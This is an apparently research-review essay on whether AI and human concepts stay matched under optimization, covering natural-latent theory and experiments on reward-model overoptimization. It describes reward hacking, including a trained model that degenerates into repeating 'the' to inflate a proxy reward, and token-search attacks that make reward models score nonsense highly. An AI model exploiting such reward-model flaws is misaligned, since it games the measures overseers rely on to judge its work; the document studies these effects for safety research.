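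Alice's distribution is P and Bob's is Q. Under P, the output nearly always equals the input, and each matching pair is 2^50 times as likely under P as under Q, so KL(P‖Q) is about 50 bits. Under Q, the output nearly always differs from the input, and each differing pair is 2^50 times as likely under Q as under P, so KL(Q‖P) is also about 50 bits. Either agent would need about 50 bits of evidence to adopt the other's view, which is very little compared with the million bits in the message.

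Alice can use the message, Λ = Y1, as her latent. It is an exact mediator, and the input determines it. The output leaves a million bits undetermined only if the channel is broken, so the average entropy is about 2^(−50) × 1,000,000, or a billionth of a bit. Bob can use a constant, which both observations determine exactly. It leaves a million shared bits unexplained only if the channel works, which again contributes about a billionth of a bit on average. Both latents are almost perfectly natural, but Alice's contains a million bits of information about the observables and Bob's contains none.

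Near-perfect naturality doesn't guarantee that the latents match, because each agent averages the errors over their own distribution. The case where Alice's latent would be unsuitable for Bob has a weight of only 2^(−50) in her average, and the case where Bob's would be unsuitable for Alice has the same weight in his. Requiring smaller errors would not rule out this kind of example. With N bits in the message and a probability of 2^(−M) for the other hypothesis, the errors are about N/2^M and the divergence is about M bits. Each extra bit of divergence halves the errors, so they can be arbitrarily small while the latents still differ by N bits.

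A divergence much smaller than 50 bits is enough to make one agent's natural latent unnatural for another. The example above does need at least 20 bits or so for a million-bit message, since otherwise the latents would no longer be nearly natural. But suppose Alice instead thinks the channel works with probability 1%, while Bob's view stays the same. Then KL(P‖Q) is only about 0.42 bits, and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.015 bits. Bob's constant latent still has an error of a billionth of a bit under his own distribution, but it leaves about 10,000 bits unexplained under Alice's.

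### Three repairs and a reply

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* suggests three ways to repair the theory. The first is to measure closeness with something other than KL divergence. Limiting the ratio between the two agents' probabilities would exclude the example, where this ratio reaches 2^50. However, the post also gives reasons to keep KL, namely its useful properties and its links to information theory and thermodynamics.

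The second repair still uses KL but adds a requirement on the latents. In the example, each agent could instead build a latent by resampling, drawing a new Y1 from its distribution given Y2 and a new Y2 from its distribution given Y1. Alice's resampled latent nearly always contains the message and Bob's is nearly always noise, so they still differ by about a million bits in what they reveal. But the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what any value of the latent implies about the observables. An addition to the post proves such a bound for resampled latents over any two distributions, but calls it "mediocre" because it grows with the number of variables. A disagreement of 100 bits, though small compared with a million, is far too large to guarantee anything about a yes-or-no question.

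The third repair removes the disagreement by assuming that the environment has a single true distribution, and requires both agents to find latents that are approximately natural under it. But the agents would still have to judge naturality from their own limited observations, which in the example might never include a case that shows which of them is wrong.

Several commenters replied that the example doesn't reveal a fault in natural latents, because Alice and Bob hold different theories of the channel and so ought to have different concepts. One commenter compared them to neuroscientists before and after a decisive experiment, since a short paper can rightly change which concepts a scientist uses for an entire brain. Even the names on the paper and a glance at the abstract might be enough, so the size of an update need not be proportional to the size of the system. Another commenter expected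 such jumps wherever a system has phase changes, but would be more comfortable if they were rare.

Another suggestion was that real agents wouldn't derive one latent from a mixture of incompatible theories. People usually keep the theories separate, with different concepts for each, and try to find out which is right. If Alice reasoned this way, she would also have Bob's concept, attached to a theory she considers very unlikely.

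The commenters seem right that Alice and Bob should have different concepts. But someone checking an AI still can't infer from similar predictions that its concepts are similar to ours. Even if its predictions diverge from ours by only a few dozen bits over a large system, its concepts may be entirely different, and it matters little to us if the AI is being reasonable. Whether models trained on similar data ever differ in this way is an empirical question, and one commenter doubted that they do.

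### Selecting from an agreed distribution

Even if two agents agree exactly on the distribution, their latents may stop matching under selection. Suppose H(R|Λ) is at most ε, and the optimizer keeps only a set of outcomes with probability p. The average uncertainty about R among the selected outcomes can then be as high as ε/p, the same 1/p increase as for KL divergence.

For example, let R be the human concept of a safe plan, with the values safe and unsafe, let Λ be the AI's version of it, and let ε = 0.01 bits. If we translate each value of Λ into the more likely value of R, the translation is wrong for at most 0.5% of ordinary plans. After 5 bits of selection, it may be wrong for 16% of the remaining plans. After 7.6 bits, equivalent to keeping the best plan out of 200, it may be wrong for all of them.

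Whether this happens depends on what the optimizer selects for. Given the bias of Carol's coin, the uncertainty about the majority is about 0.04 bits on average, but nearly all of it is at biases close to one half. Searching a large collection for the fairest coins and keeping those within 0.01 of one half takes less than 6 bits of selection. Among these coins, the uncertainty is about 0.94 bits, so knowing the bias barely helps predict the majority. The same amount of selection for the coins most biased toward heads would remove practically all of the uncertainty.

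A search for plans could resemble either case. Two versions of a concept are most likely to differ on unusual plans that are hard to classify. If such plans also score highly, selection will favour them, as happens when a judge's widest errors fall on bad outcomes.

Selection can also put Bob in Alice's situation. Under Bob's distribution, the output equals the input with a probability of about 2^(−50). An optimizer that selects for a perfect copy applies about 50 bits of selection, and in the selected cases Bob's constant latent leaves a million bits unexplained. The bound gives the same figure, since a billionth of a bit divided by 2^(−50) is about a million bits. The agents don't have to disagree for this to happen, because Bob's own model includes the cases where his concept fails.

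### Disagreement and intervention

When the agents also disagree about the distribution, the two problems compound. Suppose the translation of "safe" is wrong for 0.5% of plans under the AI's model. If the true distribution has a KL divergence of 0.1 bits from that model, the translation may actually be wrong for about 5% of plans. Every selected plan could then be mistranslated after only 4.3 bits of selection, rather than 7.6. More data can reduce the disagreement, but it wouldn't change how selection affects any error the latents have under the true distribution.

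Actions cause a different problem because they can change the distribution itself. The temperature of a gas is a natural latent as long as the gas is at equilibrium. If someone heats one half of the container, the two halves have different temperatures, and measuring one no longer reveals the other. No single number is then both redundant and a mediator. A heater can make one half 1% hotter than average in minutes. With 10^20 molecules in each half, finding the same difference by chance would take on the order of 10^16 bits of selection.

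The translation theorem does not apply to the heated gas unless the agents also agree on the new distribution and find a natural latent over it. A commenter on the tiny mixtures example made the related point that people want abstractions to control the world as well as to predict it, so a good measure of distance between two models should depend on what each predicts after an intervention. Two models would then count as close if they led to similar actions. This requirement is attractive for an AI that will act on its concepts, but nobody in the discussion turned it into a theorem.

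### Whether a shared concept must withstand search

Wentworth's main argument for natural latents is that they make it possible to identify a target at all. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, he argues that they offer a way to connect a neural network's internal variables with a human's, and applies this to what he calls the pointers problem. People care about things like trees and other people, which are variables in their own models of the world, and a designer has to specify what those variables correspond to in the AI's model. If the variables are natural, the AI's model should contain close counterparts. That would be valuable progress, since without a counterpart the AI would have nothing to aim at. But the argument concerns concepts under an ordinary distribution, and the error bounds do not extend it to the results of a strong search.

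*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* is more cautious. According to the post, any concept an AI shares with people will have a remainder that one side cannot recover from its own observations. The useful questions are then how large this remainder is for the concepts people care about, and when it is small enough for those concepts to be reliable. The calculations above suggest that reliability depends as much on the amount of selection as on the size of the remainder.

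Some critics doubted that the mathematics supported even the claims about ordinary distributions. Nate Soares of MIRI shared the hope that even a superintelligence would need some human concepts, just as anyone predicting a gas needs the concept of energy unless they can simulate every molecule. But he found that one of Wentworth's central theorems held only for infinitely many variables, with no useful error bounds for finitely many. He objected that it therefore did not support any conclusions about a concept such as windows, of which there are finitely many. Soares recommended a more thorough critique by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner over his own.

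Both critiques came before the 2025 theorem, which answers this particular objection because it needs only two observables and its error bound has small constants. Soares's broader complaint was that Wentworth did careless technical work and then built on it enthusiastically. The failed resampling lemma gives this some support, although Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged the error within days and Lorell's replacement has a machine-checked proof.

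Wentworth gives another reason to worry about search. In *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?*, he conjectured that observing k bits lets a system perform at most k additional bits of optimization, where optimization means how much its actions control the outcome. This is true in the simplest case. If the outcome is 1 when an action bit differs from a random bit, and 0 otherwise, someone who sees the random bit has one bit of control over the outcome, while someone who cannot see it has none.

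Wentworth then found a counterexample. A channel transmits a million-bit message, but only if the sender also supplies the right 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password controls about a billionth of a bit of the output on average, while a sender who knows the password controls a million bits, so 50 bits of observation multiply the sender's control by 2^50. The tiny mixtures example grew out of this one. The password example matters for shared concepts because an AI might learn one short fact and gain access to an enormous range of outcomes that nobody had considered when they compared its concepts with ours.

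*One Bit of Observation Can Unlock Many of Optimization* replies that knowledge has this effect only if the world is already set up to allow it. A password is powerful because someone built a lock, and the post raises the question of whether such locks could arise spontaneously under natural laws. This condition limits the conclusion for a gas or a forest, but it is less reassuring for an AI with access to computers and banks, because people have built many locks there.

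Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, has argued that an agent doesn't have to search for whatever its own evaluation rates highest. He contrasts a child who wants to work hard at school with one who wants to make plans that an imagined version of his mother would rate highly. The second child has a reason to look for plans that would fool the imagined mother. The first child's idea of hard work may be imperfect, but he has no reason to look for flaws in it, because exploiting them wouldn't count as working hard. On this view, a concept can guide an agent well without being accurate on every conceivable plan.

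This is a serious objection to assuming unlimited search, and the bounds can quantify it. The best-of-N guarantee implies that if a translation is wrong for 0.5% of plans, it is wrong for at most 5% of the choices of an agent that picks one plan out of ten. But the argument holds only if the agent considers few plans or doesn't favour those its concept overrates. An agent designing a new drug may need to compare millions of candidates, and it must use some evaluation to compare them. Training also selects among possible agents, using a reward that is only a proxy, so this search can exploit errors even if the resulting agent never looks for them.

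## Simulations and measurements on reward models

The theorems show what follows from a given kind of error, but not which kind real reward models make. To find out, researchers need a target they can still measure after optimization, but human judgement is too slow and expensive for millions of outputs. Most experiments therefore use a stand-in, such as a larger reward model, an answer key or a set of program tests.

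### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and had it label about 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in gold score closely followed

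- d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and
- d(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are positive constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. With independent normal errors, the gain would be roughly proportional to d. The terms with β describe the departure from that case.

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. If a curve peaked at 2.5 nats, or about 33 samples, the gain would fall to zero at 10 nats, or about 60,000 samples. The curve for reinforcement learning returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

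Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but not the gold score, so it worked much like early stopping.

The gold model was itself a network trained on human judgements. If both networks overrated an answer, its higher gold score would count as an improvement, so people might have become dissatisfied sooner than the curves suggest. The curves also don't show why the gold score fell. Either heavy-tailed errors or light-tailed errors that depend on the target could have caused the fall.

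### Measuring the tail of a reward model

Kwa and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by measuring the tails of the reward distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B. They gave each model 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Starling score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by the chat model Llama 2 7B.

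One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which takes the k largest values and averages the logarithm of their ratio to the (k+1)th largest. If the tail is a power law x^(−a), the estimate settles near 1/a. For normal data with mean zero, it keeps falling, from about 0.21 for the top 5% to 0.13 for the top 1% and 0.08 for the top 0.1%. A single estimate is therefore not very informative, and one has to check whether it stays constant as k changes.

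The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for Llama's texts did too, though their Hill estimate did not settle. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because their Hill estimate was about 0.20 in part of the range, which would fit a power law with exponent 5, but fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results for Llama's texts because a chat model is a more realistic starting point for training than random tokens.

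These random samples could miss rare exceptions. Even if none of 16,000 sampled texts has an abnormal score, up to about one in 5,300 texts could have one (at 95% confidence), and a training run that generates millions of texts could produce hundreds of them.

### Searching for extreme inputs

Random sampling finds extreme scores inefficiently, so Kwa and colleagues also used a search method that repeatedly replaces tokens to raise Starling's score. After 1,000 rounds, the best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's texts. The natural logarithm of this text's probability under Llama was −1,339.7, or about −10 per token, so the text was not much more likely than if Llama had picked every token at random from its 32,000-token vocabulary.

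Suppose a policy produces this text 1% of the time and otherwise writes like Llama. Its KL divergence from Llama is approximately

0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats,

and its average reward rises by

0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257 points.

(The paper prints a minus sign where each formula needs a plus, but its results are correct.)

This is a very inefficient way to raise the score. Keeping only the best-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own texts would use the same 13.35 nats and raise the average by about 4.8 standard deviations if the scores are normal. Catastrophic Goodhart requires rewards that grow faster than the negative logarithm of their probability, and a text as improbable as this one would need a reward of more than 1,300 to gain even one point per nat.

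However, the calculation uses the probability of only one text. A huge number of other texts may score 2.24 or more, and their combined probability could be far higher. The search also aimed for high reward alone, rather than a good combination of reward and probability. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and that a stronger search might find a tail heavy enough to cause trouble.

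They attribute the fall of the gold score to dependence between error and target because these tails appear light. The inference is plausible but indirect, since nobody measured the tails of the reward models that Gao and colleagues used. Light-tailed rewards also only suggest light-tailed errors, because measuring the errors would require the true reward of every text.

### Experiments with artificial errors

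Constructing the error avoids this problem. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N with N up to 65,536, running 100 trials for each setting. The target and error were independent. The target had a standard deviation of 2 and the error, where possible, a standard deviation of 1, so the proxy was mostly accurate in ordinary samples.

With normal error, the selected target value rose throughout. The simulations also combined two target distributions (normal, and Student t with 10 degrees of freedom) with three heavy-tailed errors (lognormal, and Student t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom). In five of these six combinations, the target value peaked somewhere between 100 and 1,000 samples and then started to fall. In the sixth, it peaked at around 100,000, at the edge of the range. With a Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, selection never helped noticeably.

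The limit theorem predicts that one of the five falls should reverse in a large enough search. The error in that case is lognormal, and a lognormal tail eventually becomes lighter than any power law, including the tail of the Student t target. But if the logarithm of the error has a standard deviation of 1, the target value would take more than 10^40 samples to recover. The result of any real search therefore depends on which tail is heavier at the scores the search reaches, even if the order reverses at higher scores.

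Gui and colleagues simulated a much larger grid of 162 settings, combining three target distributions, nine kinds of error and six correlations between proxy and target. For each setting they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates. They counted a downturn only if the fall from the best N to N = 512 was statistically clear.

For a target spread evenly over a bounded range, all 24 settings with Student t errors of 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom had downturns. None of the other 30 settings did. With 30 degrees of freedom, the target value was still rising at 512 samples, although theory predicts an eventual fall there too. Which settings had downturns also depended on the target distribution. There were 28 downturns when answers were either right or wrong and 17 when the target was normally distributed.

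A higher correlation delayed the downturn and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the best N from 12 to 32 and reduced the fall from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the target. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the best N was 128 and the fall was only 0.02, which would be hard to notice in practice.

One kind of error in the grid was proportional to the size of the target, like that of the judge whose errors grow with a plan's effect. It caused no downturns, because the best and worst outcomes in these simulations were equally far from zero and so equally hard to judge. High scores therefore still favoured good outcomes.

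These simulations confirm the calculations and show how large a search has to be before the limits matter. They can't show which errors real reward models make, because the researchers chose the errors.

### Whether training finds the extreme outputs

Kwa and colleagues tested whether training finds the bad policies that a KL penalty allows. They trained a model with a billion parameters using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used a reward model as the true reward and added a heavy-tailed error to it to create the proxy. The error depended on how often the word "the" appeared in the answer. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to target a fixed divergence and did not clip the rewards.

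Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more instances of "the" than usual. Later it wrote almost nothing but "the", and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. An ordinary training method can therefore find an extreme output, at least when the reward rises gradually along the way. Here each additional "the" raised the reward slightly, but there would be no such path if the model had to produce a rare password before receiving any reward. Kwa and colleagues note that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

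Zhang and colleagues used a less artificial error. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small proxy reward model and evaluated it with a stronger reward model not used in training. To make the proxy heavy-tailed, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a score of 1 stays at 1, but a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

This transformation would not affect best-of-N, but it would change training with a KL penalty. At β = 1, the optimal policy for the original scores multiplies the base model's odds of giving an answer with score 2 rather than one with score 1 by e (about 2.7). After the transformation, the factor is e^255 (about 10^111).

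Zhang and colleagues trained for up to 1,500 steps and evaluated on 128 new prompts every 10 steps. When the proxy was heavy-tailed, the stronger model's score under the KL penalty rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off. They found the same pattern when they added heavy-tailed noise to the reward instead of transforming it.

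The result is in the direction the theory predicts, but the comparison is biased towards the Rényi penalties. Every run used a weight β of 1, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two policies, so the Rényi penalty was at least as strong for any given policy. A larger β might have improved the KL runs too. Isolating the effect of the divergence would require choosing the best weight separately for each penalty, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in their environments.

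Zhang and colleagues also studied attacks that search over tokens, rather than over meaningful sentences, to produce text that a reward model scores extremely highly, even though the text can be complete nonsense. They report that Rényi penalties again limited the growth of extreme rewards and kept the proxy closer to an external measure of quality than a KL penalty did. These attacks matter because the heavy tail comes from the reward model's own weaknesses rather than from a formula. They also give some support to Kwa and colleagues' warning that a stronger search could find what theirs had missed, although success against one reward model doesn't show how common the weakness is.

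### Best-of-N with an answer key

A gold reward model isn't needed when problems have checkable answers. Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 and each of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Four reward models each scored every answer twice, with and without the question, giving 16 combinations of problem set, reward model and input.

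When the reward models were given the question, accuracy did not clearly fall in any of the eight cases, even with 256 samples. Accuracy clearly fell in only one of all 16 cases, when the reward model Tulu-3 8B was given only the answers on MATH-500. In that case, it peaked at 4 samples and was 6 percentage points lower at 256.

To find the cause, they repeated the test, replacing the question first with a placeholder and then with questions from other problems. The table shows how often a right answer outscored a wrong one (the rank accuracy), the N with the highest accuracy, and how far accuracy fell from there to N = 256.

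| What Tulu saw | Rank accuracy | Best N | Fall by N = 256, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 (unclear) |
| Answer only | 58% | 4 | 6.0 |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 (unclear) |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 (unclear) |

The clear fall disappeared with the placeholder, which contains no more information about the problem than an empty space, so the missing question can't be the whole explanation. In the answer-only test, the answer also appeared where Tulu normally receives a user's message, and this unfamiliar format probably contributed to the failure. An engineer could easily introduce such a mismatch by accident, and it would matter far more at 256 samples than at 4.

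### Sixty-five public cases

Gui and colleagues then analysed public data on 13 reward models and five tasks: mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, following instructions and Python programming. Each prompt had 32 answers. For each of the 65 pairs of task and reward model, they compared the average accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers with that of all 32. They call the difference the tail excess. A negative value means the top four answers are less accurate than answers picked at random.

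It was negative in only six pairs, all of them in programming.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Best N | Accuracy lost by N = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |

Only Eurus clearly showed the rise and then fall that theory predicts. For the last four models in the table, even going from one sample to two made the result worse. Nemotron is by far the largest of the six, so size did not prevent poor results.

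None of these models judged ordinary programs well. The best ranked a right program above a wrong one 54% of the time, and four did worse than chance. The failures were therefore common enough that a test on a few hundred random programs would have revealed most of them. The data did not show the danger that theory describes, in which a proxy is excellent on ordinary outputs and terrible on extreme ones. But with 32 answers per prompt, this could hardly have appeared unless the terrible outputs were fairly common.

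Kwa and colleagues also tested the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and its scores looked approximately normal. They used short chat texts rather than programs, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, light-tailed scores on chat texts evidently did not make Starling safe to use for selecting programs.

The wrong programs with top scores were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were more likely to be valid Python and to define the requested function, but less likely to include examples or checks. This suggests that the reward models gave higher scores to polished programs. If so, the error would depend on the target only through the kind of answer. Gui and colleagues caution that these are correlations and don't identify what the models responded to.

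The failures also depended on which language model had written the programs. Eurus's top choices were 13 points more accurate than average among programs by Llama 3 8B, but 13 points less accurate among programs by Claude 3 Haiku. The other five reward models showed the same reversal. So no number of samples is safe for a reward model in general, and a test on one language model's outputs may not apply to another's.

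### What predicts a failure

To see which measurements give a useful warning, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each pair into two halves. If the tail excess was negative on one half, they chose the best N on that half and tested it as a limit on the other. They then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests. Limiting N clearly improved accuracy in nine of them.

They compared predictors by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen success. A perfect predictor has an AUC of 1 and a coin flip has 0.5. The tail excess had an AUC of 0.983 and ordinary rank accuracy had 0.972, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The spread of the top scores had an AUC of only 0.355, but with so few failures, that is still consistent with guessing.

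The poor result for spread weakens the inference from light-tailed rewards to harmless errors. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether the highest ones belong to right or wrong answers. The early-stopping rule of Yano and colleagues, which also sees only the scores, would probably mistake wrong answers for right ones with the four models whose rank accuracy is below 50%. (The result concerns best-of-32 and may not carry over to training with a KL penalty.)

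Rank accuracy was a good predictor in these cases, almost as good as the tail excess. This is encouraging for modest searches, but it isn't evidence about searches over thousands of answers, where much rarer defects matter. Both predictors also need an answer key, which engineers lack for the tasks where they rely on reward models most.

The limits on N raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points in the six failing pairs and 0.85 points over all 65 pairs. A softer rule, which picks randomly among all 32 answers but favours those with high ranks, raised it by 9.2 and 0.68 points.

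### Adjusting the selection to the scores

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) nevertheless uses the scores alone to decide how strongly to select. The method interpolates between an optimistic rule and a cautious one. An answer's weight grows exponentially with its score under the optimistic rule, as in the optimal policy under a KL penalty, but only linearly under the cautious rule, as with a chi-squared penalty.

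They scale all scores to between 0 and 1, then estimate a number κ for each prompt from its highest scores. The chance that a score lies within u of the maximum is roughly u^(1/κ), so about 10% of answers score above 0.9 when κ = 1, but only one in 10 billion does when κ = 0.1. The order of the penalty is 1 + κ/(κ + κ0), where κ0 is a typical value of κ, so it ranges from 1 (KL) to 2 (chi-squared).

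Hsu and colleagues describe a large κ as a heavy tail, meaning that many answers score close to the maximum. A score between 0 and 1 is always light-tailed in the sense used for the theorems. The experiments are therefore evidence about how to select among answers when many score close to the maximum, rather than about heavy-tailed errors.

They used problems in school and competition mathematics, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. They had three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters each generate 4,096 answers per prompt, and four reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters score them. They then selected from sets of 1 to 1,024 answers and averaged the results over 10 trials.

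With best-of-N and the exponential rule, accuracy typically rose and then fell as the number of samples grew, even though the proxy score kept rising. The linear rule avoided the fall but stopped improving early. The adaptive method also avoided the fall and reached a higher accuracy than the linear rule. The same pattern appeared on a set of general instructions, where another reward model served as a substitute for human preferences.

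The falls in accuracy seem to conflict with the experiments by Gui and colleagues, in which none of the reward models given the mathematics questions clearly failed. The searches in this study were up to four times as large, and several of its reward models were older and smaller. Either difference might explain the conflicting results. Both studies used fairly small language models, so their results may not hold for the strongest current ones.

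It is less clear why adapting to the scores helps, given that the spread of scores predicted failure so poorly. A compromise between the two rules may work well on most prompts, and the estimate of κ may add little. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 samples, since it uses only about the square root of N scores, and that their formula for the order is a heuristic. Comparing the method with a fixed order of about 1.5 would show how much the adaptation contributes.

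### Whether shared concepts still match after optimization

These experiments all compare scores, and none tests whether an internal concept that two models share still matches after an optimizer has selected for one model's version of it. No direct test of this kind seems to exist for approximate natural latents, so no known experiment has supported the bounds on their errors under selection or shown them to fail.

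The experiments of Gao and colleagues come closest to testing whether approximately matching concepts survive strong optimization. Their proxy was trained on the gold model's preferences, and the agreement between the two did not survive strong optimization. But agreement between scores is a much weaker condition than the natural latent condition. Two networks can give similar scores for different reasons, and nobody checked whether the proxy's score could be inferred from each of two separate parts of an answer.

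A direct test would not need a large search. Researchers could train two language models separately, find a variable in each that represents the same yes-or-no concept, and measure on ordinary texts how many bits of uncertainty about one variable remain given the other. They could then select the texts that one model rates as the clearest examples of the concept and repeat the measurement on them.

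The comparison would show how close real models come to the worst case that the bounds allow. The uncertainty might fall, as it does when we select the coins most biased toward heads. A harder test would be to select for a goal that merely uses the concept, such as a persuasive plan that the model still rates as honest. This would show whether optimization favors the texts on which the two models disagree.
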